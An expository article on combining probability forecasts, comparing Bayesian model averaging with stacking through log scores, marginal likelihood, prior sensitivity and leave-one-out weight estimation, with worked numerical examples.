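# Stacking and Bayesian Model Averaging as Rules for Combining Forecasts

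## Combining probability forecasts: the basic notions

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Here each forecast is a probability distribution rather than a single number. For instance, a central bank may have three models that give different distributions for next quarter's inflation, but it has to report one. It could use only the model with the best record. The usual alternative is to report a weighted average of the three distributions, which requires choosing the weights.

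Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability, given the data so far, that it generated all of that data. Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the averaged forecast perform best on outcomes not used to fit the models. The two rules can give the same models very different weights, even with the same data.

*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) traces the term "opinion pool" to a 1961 paper by the statistician M. Stone, who considered a group of people with shared aims but different probabilities. Economists began with single-number forecasts. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, setting the weights from each set's past errors, and found that the composite could have a lower mean-square error than either original. They warned against discarding the worse forecast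 because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the better forecast omits, or assume a different relationship among the variables.

### Predictive densities and linear pools

A model's predictive density, written $p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})$ for model $k$ at time $t$, is the probability the model assigns to an outcome before anyone has observed it. Suppose model A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8 and model B puts it at 0.4. If it rains, their predictive densities at the outcome are 0.8 and 0.4. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the predictive density is a probability density, which can exceed one. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has density 3.99 at its centre.

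Geweke and Amisano allow a forecast to come from any source, including Bayesian models that average over their parameters, models with estimated parameters plugged in, and pure judgement. They require only that it use information available at time $t-1$ and give a complete distribution.

A linear pool is a weighted average of such densities,

$$p(y_t \mid \text{past}, w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

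With equal weights, the pool of A and B gives rain a probability of 0.6. The constraints on the weights guarantee that the pool is also a probability distribution. The pool averages the distributions rather than their centres. For example, an equally weighted pool of two normal forecasts, one centred on 0 and one on 4, each with variance 1, has two humps and a variance of 5.

Forecasters can also merge densities in other ways, such as by multiplying them. Geweke and Amisano take one argument for the linear form from McConway (1981). Suppose a forecaster has several joint forecasts of rain and temperature. They could pool the joint forecasts and then derive a temperature forecast from the result, or derive a temperature forecast from each one and pool those. Under mild conditions, only linear pools always give the same answer both ways.

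### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and scores add up over time, though much of the recent literature flips the sign and minimises. On a rainy day A scores $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$, B scores $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$, and the equal pool scores $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$. If the models repeat these forecasts for five days, three wet and two dry, A's total is −3.89, B's is −3.77 and the pool's is −3.37, so the pool beats both models. Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, point out that a convenient way to read such a total is to divide it by the number of outcomes and take the exponential, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to what happened. Here that is 0.46 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.51 for the pool.

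The first reason to choose the log score over the many alternatives is that it is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The seemingly natural rule of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome, without the logarithm, is not proper. Under that rule, someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 has an expected score of 0.52 if they report 0.6, but 0.6 if they report that rain is certain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a continuous example, in which a forecaster whose true belief is a standard normal distribution gets a higher expected score under this rule by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero.

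To see that the logarithm removes the temptation, let $p$ be the forecaster's belief and $q$ the report. The expected score lost by reporting $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of $\log(q/p)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, which is at most $\log 1 = 0$. The loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$.

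The same formula measures how far a model is from the truth when $p$ is the process that generates the outcomes. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, the divergence is 0.105 for model A, 0.081 for model B and zero for their equal pool. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping truth and forecast for model A changes the divergence from 0.105 to 0.092.

Geweke and Amisano give a less contrived example. Their first model forecasts well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 observations, its expected log score is −269.1, against −225.3 for the true distribution, a divergence of 0.44 per observation. A second model scores much worse on its own, at −307.5, but it covers the range that the first nearly rules out. A pool of the two with only 9.2 per cent of the weight on the second scores −230.3.

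The log score is also local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome, not on how the remaining probability was spread over other outcomes. It is essentially the only score that is both proper and local. To see why, let the score be a smooth function $s$ of the probability $q(y)$ given to the outcome. A forecaster with belief $p$ maximises the expected score $\sum_y p(y)\,s(q(y))$ subject to the $q(y)$ summing to one, and at the maximum $p(y)\,s'(q(y))$ is the same for every $y$. Because the score is proper, the maximum is at $q = p$, so $z\,s'(z)$ is constant and $s$ is a logarithm, up to a scale factor and an added constant. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, derive the same result from the general theory of proper scores. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that the result requires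 more than two possible outcomes. With only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local.

It is debatable whether locality is a virtue. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that are sensitive to distance, so that a forecast concentrated on 20 degrees earns some credit when the temperature turns out to be 21. They also report that forecasters who use continuous densities for data that take only certain values can inflate their log scores by placing tall spikes on those values, a problem that arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. The log score also gives minus infinity to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens.

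Pooling weakens that last objection. The pool's density is at least $w_k p_k$, so its log score on any outcome is at most $-\log w_k$ below that of member $k$. For a member with a weight of 0.1, the gap is at most 2.3.

Another advantage of the log score is that smooth changes of variable do not affect its comparisons between models, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows. If forecasters switch from prices to log prices, every model's density at the outcome changes by the same factor, so the differences between their log scores do not change. Other proper scores can reverse their ranking of two models after such a change. This matters because proper scores agree only about a perfect forecaster. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

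### The evidence as a running total of log scores

For Bayesian models the log score has another meaning, and the comparison of BMA with stacking depends on it. A Bayesian model has parameters $\theta$, a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over them, and a probability for the data given each value. Its evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability it gives to all the data once the parameters are averaged over the prior:

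$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \int p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of the first two outcomes is $p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)$. Multiplying by $p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2)$ brings in the third, and so on to the end of the series:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{past}), \qquad p(y_t \mid \text{past}) = \int p(y_t \mid \text{past}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{past})\, d\theta.$$

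The evidence of a Bayesian model is a product of one-step-ahead predictive densities, each averaged over the posterior distribution of the parameters given the data up to that point. The log evidence is therefore the model's cumulative log score for one-step forecasts.

For example, let the chance of rain $\theta$ be unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and let the record be wet, wet, dry. The evidence is $\int_0^1 \theta^2 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = 1/12$. The model's successive forecasts give the first wet day a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the dry day 1/4, and their product is also 1/12. Setting $\theta = 2/3$, the value that best fits the record, would give a higher probability, 4/27, but we know that value only after seeing all three days.

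Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, point out that the early factors depend almost entirely on the prior, so a vague prior can give a good model a low score. They simulated 100 points scattered around a sloping straight line. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the log evidence was −156.26 for the straight-line model and −158.82 for a model with no slope. Raising that variance to 10,000 lowered the straight-line model's log evidence to −160.81, so the wrong model scored higher on the same data. They suggest counting scores only after a training phase that uses perhaps a tenth or a half of the data.

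*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) dates the use of this factorisation back at least to 1984, when Philip Dawid proposed the prequential approach, which judges a model by the forecasts it produces one after another. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential". In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) state a strict form of the principle, that a measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. The log score satisfies this principle, but an ordinary significance level does not, since it generally also depends on what the forecaster would have said after histories that never occurred.

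Fong and Holmes also note that a model's evidence, read prequentially as a record of forecasts, remains meaningful when no model under consideration is true. On the textbook account, the evidence matters because the model might be true.

### Hyperparameters and empirical Bayes

A hyperparameter is a quantity one level above the parameters, typically one that sets the shape of their prior. Suppose four towns differ from the national average temperature by unknown amounts drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and a thermometer adds an error of variance 1 to each reading. The four amounts are parameters and $\tau^2$ is a hyperparameter. A full Bayesian treatment would also put a prior on $\tau^2$ and average over it.

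Empirical Bayes sets the hyperparameter to the value that maximises the evidence. With the towns' true differences averaged out, each reading is normal with variance $1 + \tau^2$. If the readings are 3, −1, 2 and −2, their mean square is 4.5, so the evidence is highest at $\tau^2 = 3.5$.

By the chain rule, empirical Bayes picks the hyperparameter whose one-step forecasts would have had the highest total log score. *Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) uses this interpretation. The same procedure can choose quantities other than the variance of a prior. The weights of a linear pool also determine a sequence of forecasts, so stacking can be read as empirical Bayes applied to those weights.

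### Whether one of the models is true

How much any of these rules can achieve depends on how the candidate models relate to the process that generated the data. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) adopt a classification from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. In the M-closed case, one of the candidate models generated the data, though nobody knows which. A simulation that draws its data from one of the candidate models is M-closed by construction.

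In the M-complete case, the true model is not among the candidates. The forecaster can describe it but uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. A rough example is a meteorologist who trusts a detailed simulation of the atmosphere but works day to day with two quick approximations to it. In the M-open case, no candidate is true and the forecaster lacks the time, knowledge or computing power to write down the true process. Most economic forecasting is M-open. Geweke and Amisano expect most econometricians to accept the statistician George Box's dictum that all models are false.

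In the M-closed case, propriety ensures that, over a long enough record, no other candidate or pool has a higher average log score than the true model. Outside that case, the best-scoring candidate is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and a pool may come closer than any candidate. If models A and B put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4 and the true chance is 0.6, the average of their forecasts is correct, although neither model is, however much data accumulates.

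## Bayesian model averaging and why its weight settles on one model

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) treats the identity of the true model as another unknown. The forecaster gives each of the $K$ candidate models a prior probability, $\Pr(M_k)$, and revises these probabilities as data come in. Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011) define $\Pr(M_k)$ as the probability that model $k$ is correct, given that one of the candidates is, and most of BMA's strengths and weaknesses result from that condition.

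### From Bayes' rule to the weights

Write $D_T$ for the outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and $p_k(D_T)$ for the evidence of model $k$. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the evidence and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$w_{T,k} = \Pr(M_k \mid D_T) = \frac{\Pr(M_k)\, p_k(D_T)}{\sum_{j} \Pr(M_j)\, p_j(D_T)}.$$

The forecast for the next outcome then follows from the law of total probability:

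$$p(y_{T+1} \mid D_T) = \sum_{k} w_{T,k}\, p_k(y_{T+1} \mid D_T).$$

This is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities of the models, not values chosen to make the pool forecast well.

A forecaster who receives outcomes one at a time does not need to recompute the evidence from the beginning. The new weight is proportional to the old weight times the density the model gave the outcome:

$$w_{t,k} = \frac{w_{t-1,k}\; p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})}{\sum_j w_{t-1,j}\; p_j(y_t \mid \text{past})}, \qquad w_{0,k} = \Pr(M_k).$$

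The denominator is the pool's density at the outcome, so a model gains weight whenever it gave the outcome a higher density than the pool did.

The two formulas agree. After $T$ updates, the weight of model $k$ is $\Pr(M_k)$ times the product of its one-step predictive densities, up to a factor common to all the models. By the chain rule, that product is the model's evidence, and rescaling the weights removes the common factor.

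In the rain example, models A and B each start with a weight of one half. A wet day doubles the odds of A against B, since 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a dry day divides them by three, since 0.6/0.2 = 3. Over three wet days followed by two dry ones, A's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.47. The batch formula gives the same final weight. The whole record has probability 0.0205 under A and 0.0230 under B, and 0.0205 is 47 per cent of their sum.

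### What the weights mean, and when BMA is optimal

A weight of 0.47 on model A is the probability that A generated all five outcomes. It is not the share of days on which A was right, or A's share in the best mixture. The calculation assumes that a single model, with parameters drawn once from their prior, generated the entire series.

If the data arose that way, the BMA pool is the actual conditional distribution of the next outcome given the past. Because the log score is proper, no other forecast based on the same past has a higher expected score. This expectation averages over the joint prior of models and parameters, and Yao and colleagues stress that BMA is not necessarily optimal for any particular set of parameter values.

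Simulations support this when the assumptions roughly hold. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, considered regressions in which the noise, the coefficients and the predictors were of similar size, and found that BMA was never worse than stacking when the true model was on the list. One list held three regressions with three predictors each and no predictor in common. With 100 observations from the first regression, the expected squared error in the coefficients was 0.03 for BMA and 0.043 for stacking. When the true model took its predictors from all three regressions, the errors were 0.56 for BMA and 0.45 for stacking. Clarke's stacking combined point estimates rather than whole distributions, so these figures are only indirect evidence about log scores.

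For many statisticians, the practical alternative to BMA was picking one model rather than stacking. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, object that analysts typically select a model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident. The effect can be large. In the earlier example of two normal forecasts, the equal pool has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from not knowing which model is right. An analyst who picks either model leaves that part out.

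In the examples of Hoeting and colleagues, BMA also predicted new data better than the selected models did. David Draper, in a comment published with the paper, was less impressed by the size of the gain. In one example, which sorted patients with cirrhosis into risk groups, the death rate in the high-risk group was 81 per cent under BMA, 75 per cent under stepwise selection and 72 per cent under the single most probable model, with standard errors of 5 or 6 points. Draper expected the gains to be largest when there are few observations per predictor. That fits the theory, because averaging helps only while the data leave real doubt about which model is best.

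### Why the weight concentrates

The doubt usually does not last. Divide the posterior probability of model $j$ by that of model $k$. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{w_{T,j}}{w_{T,k}} = \log \frac{\Pr(M_j)}{\Pr(M_k)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log p_j(y_t \mid \text{past}) - \log p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}) \Big].$$

The log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the difference between the two models' cumulative log scores. If model $j$ scores $\delta$ more per outcome in the long run, the log odds in its favor grow like $\delta T$, and the odds grow like $e^{\delta T}$. The prior odds are constant, so for any positive $\delta$ the difference in scores eventually outweighs them.

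When the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, $\delta$ is the difference between the two models' Kullback-Leibler divergences from that distribution. All the weight therefore goes to the model with the smallest divergence, even if that model is poor, because the weights depend only on the differences between the divergences.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the candidates are eight normal distributions with the same variance and the integers from 1 to 8 as means. With equal priors, the log odds of the model centred on 3 against the model centred on 4 are $n(3.5 - \bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $n$ observations. If $\bar{y}$ is 3.4, the odds are 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 100. Neither model is true, and a mixture of several candidates forecasts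 better than the model centred on 3 alone. Geweke and Amisano state that, in general, exactly one model has a limiting posterior probability of one, yet the pool with the best log score usually includes several.

The rain models are a more extreme case. With a true chance of 0.6, B's expected log score is 0.024 a day higher than A's, so BMA eventually forecasts rain with probability 0.4. From then on, it scores on average 0.081 a day less than the equal pool.

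BMA can also put nearly all its weight on one model long before it reliably favours the better one. The daily difference between the scores of A and B has a standard deviation of 0.88, far larger than its average of 0.024. After 100 days there is about one chance in four that A, the worse model, has more than 99 per cent of the weight. The expected log odds do not exceed their standard deviation until about day 1,400. In principle, more data corrects such errors, but on a computer it may not. Waxman and colleagues point out that a very small weight can underflow to zero. Because the update only multiplies the weights, that model can then never recover.

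When two models have the same average score, the weight never settles permanently on either, but at almost any late date BMA still relies on one of them, and chance determines which. Suppose the true mean in the normal example is 3.5, midway between two candidates. The log odds are then a sum of independent errors with mean zero and variance 1. They have no drift, but their typical distance from zero grows like $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 observations, the chance that one of the two models has over 90 per cent of their combined weight is 83 per cent, and after 10,000 it is 98 per cent. The model with more weight keeps changing, however long the series runs.

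A tie can also arise because one model contains the other. Suppose one model fixes the chance of rain at 0.5, another gives it a uniform prior, and exactly half the days are wet. The second model's forecasts soon settle near 0.5, so the average scores converge, but its early forecasts were worse. The odds in favour of the fixed model grow only like $\sqrt{T}$, reaching 8 to 1 after 100 days and 80 to 1 after 10,000. The concentration of weight on the fixed model does no harm here, because by then the two forecasts are nearly the same.

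### Soft model selection

*Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) brought the issue to attention in machine learning. Domingos used BMA to combine sets of classification rules and compared it with two cruder methods. One was bagging, which fits the same learner to many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting models' predictions by vote. BMA's error rates were consistently higher, which Domingos attributed to overfitting. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) tabulates the results for 26 data sets. BMA's average accuracy was 76.6 per cent, slightly below the 76.9 per cent for a single classifier and further below the 78.7 per cent for bagging.

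Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that nobody should have been surprised, because BMA is a method of "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads its weight only because the data are too limited to identify which one. Bagging and similar methods, by contrast, work by combining hypotheses to represent patterns that no single hypothesis can.

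Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles in a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is a hypothesis that the points inside it are "o" and the points outside it are "x". An equal vote of the three hypotheses classifies every point correctly. However, the circles are not placed quite symmetrically, and the points inside the topmost one are the most uniform in class, which makes it the most likely single source of the data. As the training set grows towards 100 points, BMA moves its weight from an equal vote to that circle, and its accuracy on a fixed set of test points falls.

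BMA can settle on a model that is only slightly better than the others. Minka notes that with error rates of 20 and 19.99 per cent, BMA will eventually put all its weight on the second hypothesis. How long this takes depends on the likelihood. A common choice for a classifier that gets $r$ cases right out of $n$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^r \varepsilon^{\,n-r}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate. Monteith and colleagues calculate that a classifier with 95 cases right out of 100 gets 17 times the weight of one with 94. Over 1,000 cases at the same accuracies, the ratio is about two trillion. With Minka's two error rates, the odds reach 100 to 1 after roughly 33,000 cases, if both rates hold steady.

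The circles example scores labels as right or wrong, but the rain models show the same decline under the log score. BMA starts from equal weights, which happen to be the best ones, and the data move it away from them. Domingos's later overview, *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, no longer mentions overfitting here and gives an account close to Minka's. He writes that BMA keeps the original set of hypotheses, whereas other ensembles enlarge it, and that BMA's weights are so skewed that the top classifier usually dominates.

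### Sensitivity to the priors on parameters

With a realistic amount of data, which model gets the most weight can depend on a choice of prior that has almost no effect on the forecasts. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter with a normal prior centred on 0 with scale 10, whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. The prior is already practically flat over that range, so widening its scale to 100 or 1,000 leaves the estimate unchanged but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

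The reason lies in the integral that defines the evidence. Where the likelihood is appreciable, a wide normal prior with scale $A$ has a nearly constant density of $1/(A\sqrt{2\pi})$. This constant comes out of the integral:

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{A\sqrt{2\pi}} \int p(D \mid \theta)\, d\theta.$$

The evidence is therefore proportional to $1/A$. The same constant appears in the numerator and denominator of the posterior distribution of $\theta$ and cancels, so the estimate does not change. The factor of 10 applies to the model's posterior odds rather than its probability. A model with a posterior probability of 0.5 against a single rival at scale 10 has a probability of 0.09 at scale 100 and 0.01 at scale 1,000.

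Gelman (2011), in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, regards this as the central problem with the method, because the data provide almost no information about whether $A$ should be 100, 1,000 or a million. As the prior becomes completely flat, the evidence goes to zero.

A model's log evidence is the sum of the log scores of its successive forecasts, and widening a prior lowers mainly the first few. Each tenfold widening of the prior on one parameter reduces the log evidence by $\log 10 = 2.3$ in total. In the normal example above, where the best model gained 0.1 per observation on its nearest rival, 23 observations would make up for this loss. Provided that average scores differ, a wider prior therefore delays the point at which the best model dominates but doesn't change which model that is. The loss applies to every parameter, however, so widening the priors on 15 coefficients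 tenfold lowers the log evidence by about 35. If the models' scores differ only slightly, a forecaster may never have enough data to make up for that.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that priors are part of the model. Under a prior with scale 1,000, the parameter is probably in the hundreds. If it turns out to be 0.5, the model predicted badly and deserves a low weight. On this view, the remedy is to choose priors carefully or use defaults designed for model averaging. Fernández, Ley and Steel (1998), in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, accept that diffuse priors can have unexpected effects on model probabilities, and propose standard priors for analysts with little prior information.

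Two similar simulations, each with 15 weak predictors, show how far careful priors help BMA. In the M-closed version, model $k$ is a regression on the first $k$ predictors, so the fifteenth model is true. Yao and colleagues gave each coefficient a normal prior with scale 10, although their settings imply a typical coefficient size of only about 0.5. BMA did badly even with samples large enough for almost every other method to find the true model, and they attribute this to the priors. Waxman and colleagues first tuned the priors by empirical Bayes on 1,000 points and then forecast another 5,000. BMA did very well in their M-closed version, with online stacking close behind. The longer record may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the Bayesian diagnosis.

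Better priors did not help BMA in the M-open version, where each model contains a single predictor and none is true. With the same tuning, online stacking beat BMA by a wide margin, and BMA's weight collapsed onto one model. A prior on a coefficient cannot prevent the collapse because the prior changes the log odds between models by a fixed amount, while the difference in their scores keeps growing.

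The other part of the reply is to enlarge the list of models until it contains something close to the truth. Clarke describes an idealistic Bayesian who would put a prior on the full space of possible models, and grants that this is difficult. The fallback is to use a finite list and check that the approximation loses little, which is also difficult because the posterior probabilities on the list have to converge properly. Gelman would rather build one larger continuous model that includes the candidates as special cases than average over a discrete list.

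Minka proposes a more modest enlargement, applying BMA to linear combinations of the hypotheses instead of the hypotheses themselves, so that each set of weights counts as a model. In the circle problem, the equal vote is then one of the models, and BMA converges to it. Monteith and colleagues tried this on 50 data sets, generating many combinations of classifiers and weighting them by Bayes' rule. Average accuracy was 83.9 per cent, against 81.6 per cent for ordinary BMA, 82.8 per cent for bagging and 83.6 per cent for boosting, which trains each new classifier to concentrate on its predecessors' mistakes. Three data sets account for about half of the gap between the two Bayesian methods, so the typical improvement was smaller than the difference in averages. Both methods use Bayes' rule, so the gain came from applying it to combinations of classifiers instead of individual ones.

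## Stacking: choosing weights by the log score of the combined forecast

In stacking, the forecaster chooses the weights that would have given the linear pool the highest log score on past forecasts and outcomes, without trying to identify which model generated the data. In the rain example, three wet days and two dry ones lead to equal weights on models A and B, because the equal pool forecasts rain with probability 0.6, the share of wet days. BMA's weight on A is nearly the same, at 0.47. After 100 days, 60 of them wet, stacking still gives equal weights, while BMA's weight on A has fallen to 0.09.

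### From point predictions to distributions

Yao and colleagues trace stacking to work by David Wolpert in 1992 and Leo Breiman in 1996, both on point predictions. The statistician refits every model without one observation, records what each model predicts for it, and repeats this for all the observations. The stacking weights minimise the squared error of the combined predictions. Padhraic Smyth and Wolpert applied the idea to probability densities in 1998, but most of the early work was still on point predictions.

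Economists arrived at density stacking separately. Hall and Mitchell (2004), in *"Optimal" combination of density forecasts*, pooled inflation forecasts from the Bank of England, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and a simple benchmark centred on past inflation. They chose the weights that made the pool look best calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of outcomes fell in each tenth of its distribution. Over 42 forecasts, the best weights were 0.27 on the Bank, 0.73 on the benchmark and zero on the Institute, even though the Bank's forecasts were individually the best calibrated.

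*Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* (Mitchell and Hall, 2005) switched to the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure accuracy, but still derived the weights within the BMA framework. *Combining density forecasts* (Hall and Mitchell, 2007) proposed choosing the weights that maximise the average log score of the pool itself. Geweke and Amisano adopted this objective and derived many of its mathematical properties.

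Bayesian statisticians wanted a justification for stacking that did not require one of the models to be true. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, treated the models as among the forecaster's possible actions instead of as unknown states of nature. Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, showed that with enough data the stacking weights also minimise a posterior expected loss. Yao and colleagues then extended stacking to full Bayesian predictive distributions and made it fast enough for routine use.

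### Three forms of the objective

Every version of stacking chooses the weights that maximise the log of the pool's density, summed over outcomes. The versions differ in which data they use to fit the models that forecast each outcome.

With held-out data, the forecaster fits the models to a training set $D$ and chooses the weights on $n$ further outcomes:

$$\max_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid D).$$

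This is simple but uses data inefficiently, since the outcomes that set the weights do not help to fit the models.

The leave-one-out form avoids the waste. Each model forecasts $y_i$ from all the other observations, written $y_{-i}$:

$$\max_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}).$$

For a time series, leaving out one observation would let a model forecast March with the help of April. The one-step-ahead form uses only earlier data:

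$$\max_w \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}).$$

The first $t_0$ outcomes are used only to train the models. Exponentiating the sum gives the product of the pool's successive forecasts, which is a marginal likelihood called the stacking evidence. In the leave-one-out and one-step forms, the forecaster then applies the chosen weights to models fitted to all the data.

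In a comment published with the paper by Yao and colleagues, Philip Dawid argues for the sequential form even when the data have no natural order. He objects that cross-validation has little foundational theory and does not extend easily beyond independent, identically distributed observations. Le and Clarke's result supplies some of the missing theory, but only for large samples. His second objection is a good reason to use one-step forecasts whenever the data come in sequence.

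### Why in-sample densities will not do

Scoring each model on the data used to fit it would favour models that overfit those data, although fitting each model only once would be much easier.

Suppose we have 100 draws from a standard normal distribution and two candidate models. The first is the true distribution, and the second is the average of 100 narrow normal humps, one centered on each observation, with standard deviation 0.001. The second model's density is at least 3.99 at every observation, whereas the true density never exceeds 0.40, so in-sample stacking would put all the weight on the second model. When an observation is left out, its hump disappears. The nearest remaining hump is typically many standard deviations away, so the second model's density at the left-out observation is practically zero. Stacking with these leave-one-out densities therefore gives the true model essentially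 all the weight.

Most overfitting is less obvious, but leave-one-out scores penalise it in the same way. Yao and colleagues stacked eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh switched away from wells contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave negligible weight to the most complicated model, which included flexible interactions between distance and arsenic level.

### Approximating leave-one-out

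Exact leave-one-out requires fitting every model $n$ times. With 3,020 observations, a Bayesian model that takes an hour to fit would need about four months of computing.

A shortcut starts from simulated parameter values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$, drawn from the posterior distribution given all the data. If the observations are independent given the parameters, removing $y_i$ from the data divides the posterior density at each $\theta$ by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$, up to a constant. The existing draws can therefore stand in for draws from the leave-one-out posterior, provided each one counts in proportion to $r_s = 1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)$:

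$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{\sum_s r_s\, p(y_i \mid \theta_s)}{\sum_s r_s} = \frac{S}{\sum_s r_s}.$$

This technique is importance sampling. Suppose three draws give $y_i$ densities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01. Their plain average, the in-sample density, is 0.24. The ratios $r_s$ are 2.5, 3.3 and 100, so the leave-one-out estimate is 0.028. This is lower than the in-sample density, as it should be, but the third draw has 94 per cent of the total weight. Even with thousands of draws, the estimate can depend on whether the simulation produced a few extreme ones.

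Pareto-smoothed importance sampling reduces this instability. For each model and observation, Yao and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of a distribution's upper tail, to the largest 20 per cent of the ratios. They replace each of those ratios with the value the fitted distribution implies for its rank. If the estimated shape parameter, $\hat{k}$, exceeds 0.7, the tail is too heavy for the approximation to be trustworthy, and they refit the model without that observation. The approximation was also poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, which is one source of unstable weights in small samples.

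### Concavity and the optimality condition

For any one outcome, the pool's density is a linear function of the weights. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of such logarithms. With two models and a weight $w$ on the first, the second derivative of the total score is

$$-\sum_t \left[ \frac{p_1(y_t) - p_2(y_t)}{w\,p_1(y_t) + (1-w)\,p_2(y_t)} \right]^2,$$

which is never positive (here $p_k(y_t)$ is short for $p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})$). The objective therefore has no local peaks to trap a search. In 2009, Geweke and Amisano found the best pool of six models for 7,324 days of stock returns in 0.22 seconds.

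The weights at the maximum satisfy a simple condition. Write $q(y_t) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(y_t)$ for the pool's density. Increasing $w_k$ slightly, before any adjustment for the constraint that the weights sum to one, raises the total score at the rate

$$g_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_k(y_t)}{q(y_t)}.$$

At the best weights, moving a little weight from one model to another cannot help. Every model with positive weight must therefore have the same value of $g_k$, say $\lambda$, and a model with zero weight can have at most $\lambda$. To find $\lambda$, multiply each $g_k$ by $w_k$ and add them up. The numerators sum to the pool's own density, so the total is $T$. Since the weights sum to one, the total is also $\lambda$. Dividing by $T$ gives

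$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_k(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = 1 \ \text{ if } w_k > 0, \qquad \le 1 \ \text{ if } w_k = 0.$$

At the optimum, a model has positive weight only if the ratio of its density to the pool's averages exactly one. Because the objective is concave, any weights that satisfy the first-order conditions are optimal.

The condition compares a model with the pool, so a model's own log score does not settle whether it gets weight. Geweke and Amisano illustrate this with three models and two outcomes:

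| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Equal pool of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density at first outcome | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Density at second outcome | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Total log score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

Model 1 has the best score of the three, but its density relative to the pool averages 0.4/0.55 = 0.73, so its stacking weight is zero. For models 2 and 3, this average is exactly 1. Without model 3, model 1 would get two thirds of the weight and model 2 the rest. The higher-scoring of two models always gets some weight, but the highest-scoring of three or more may get none.

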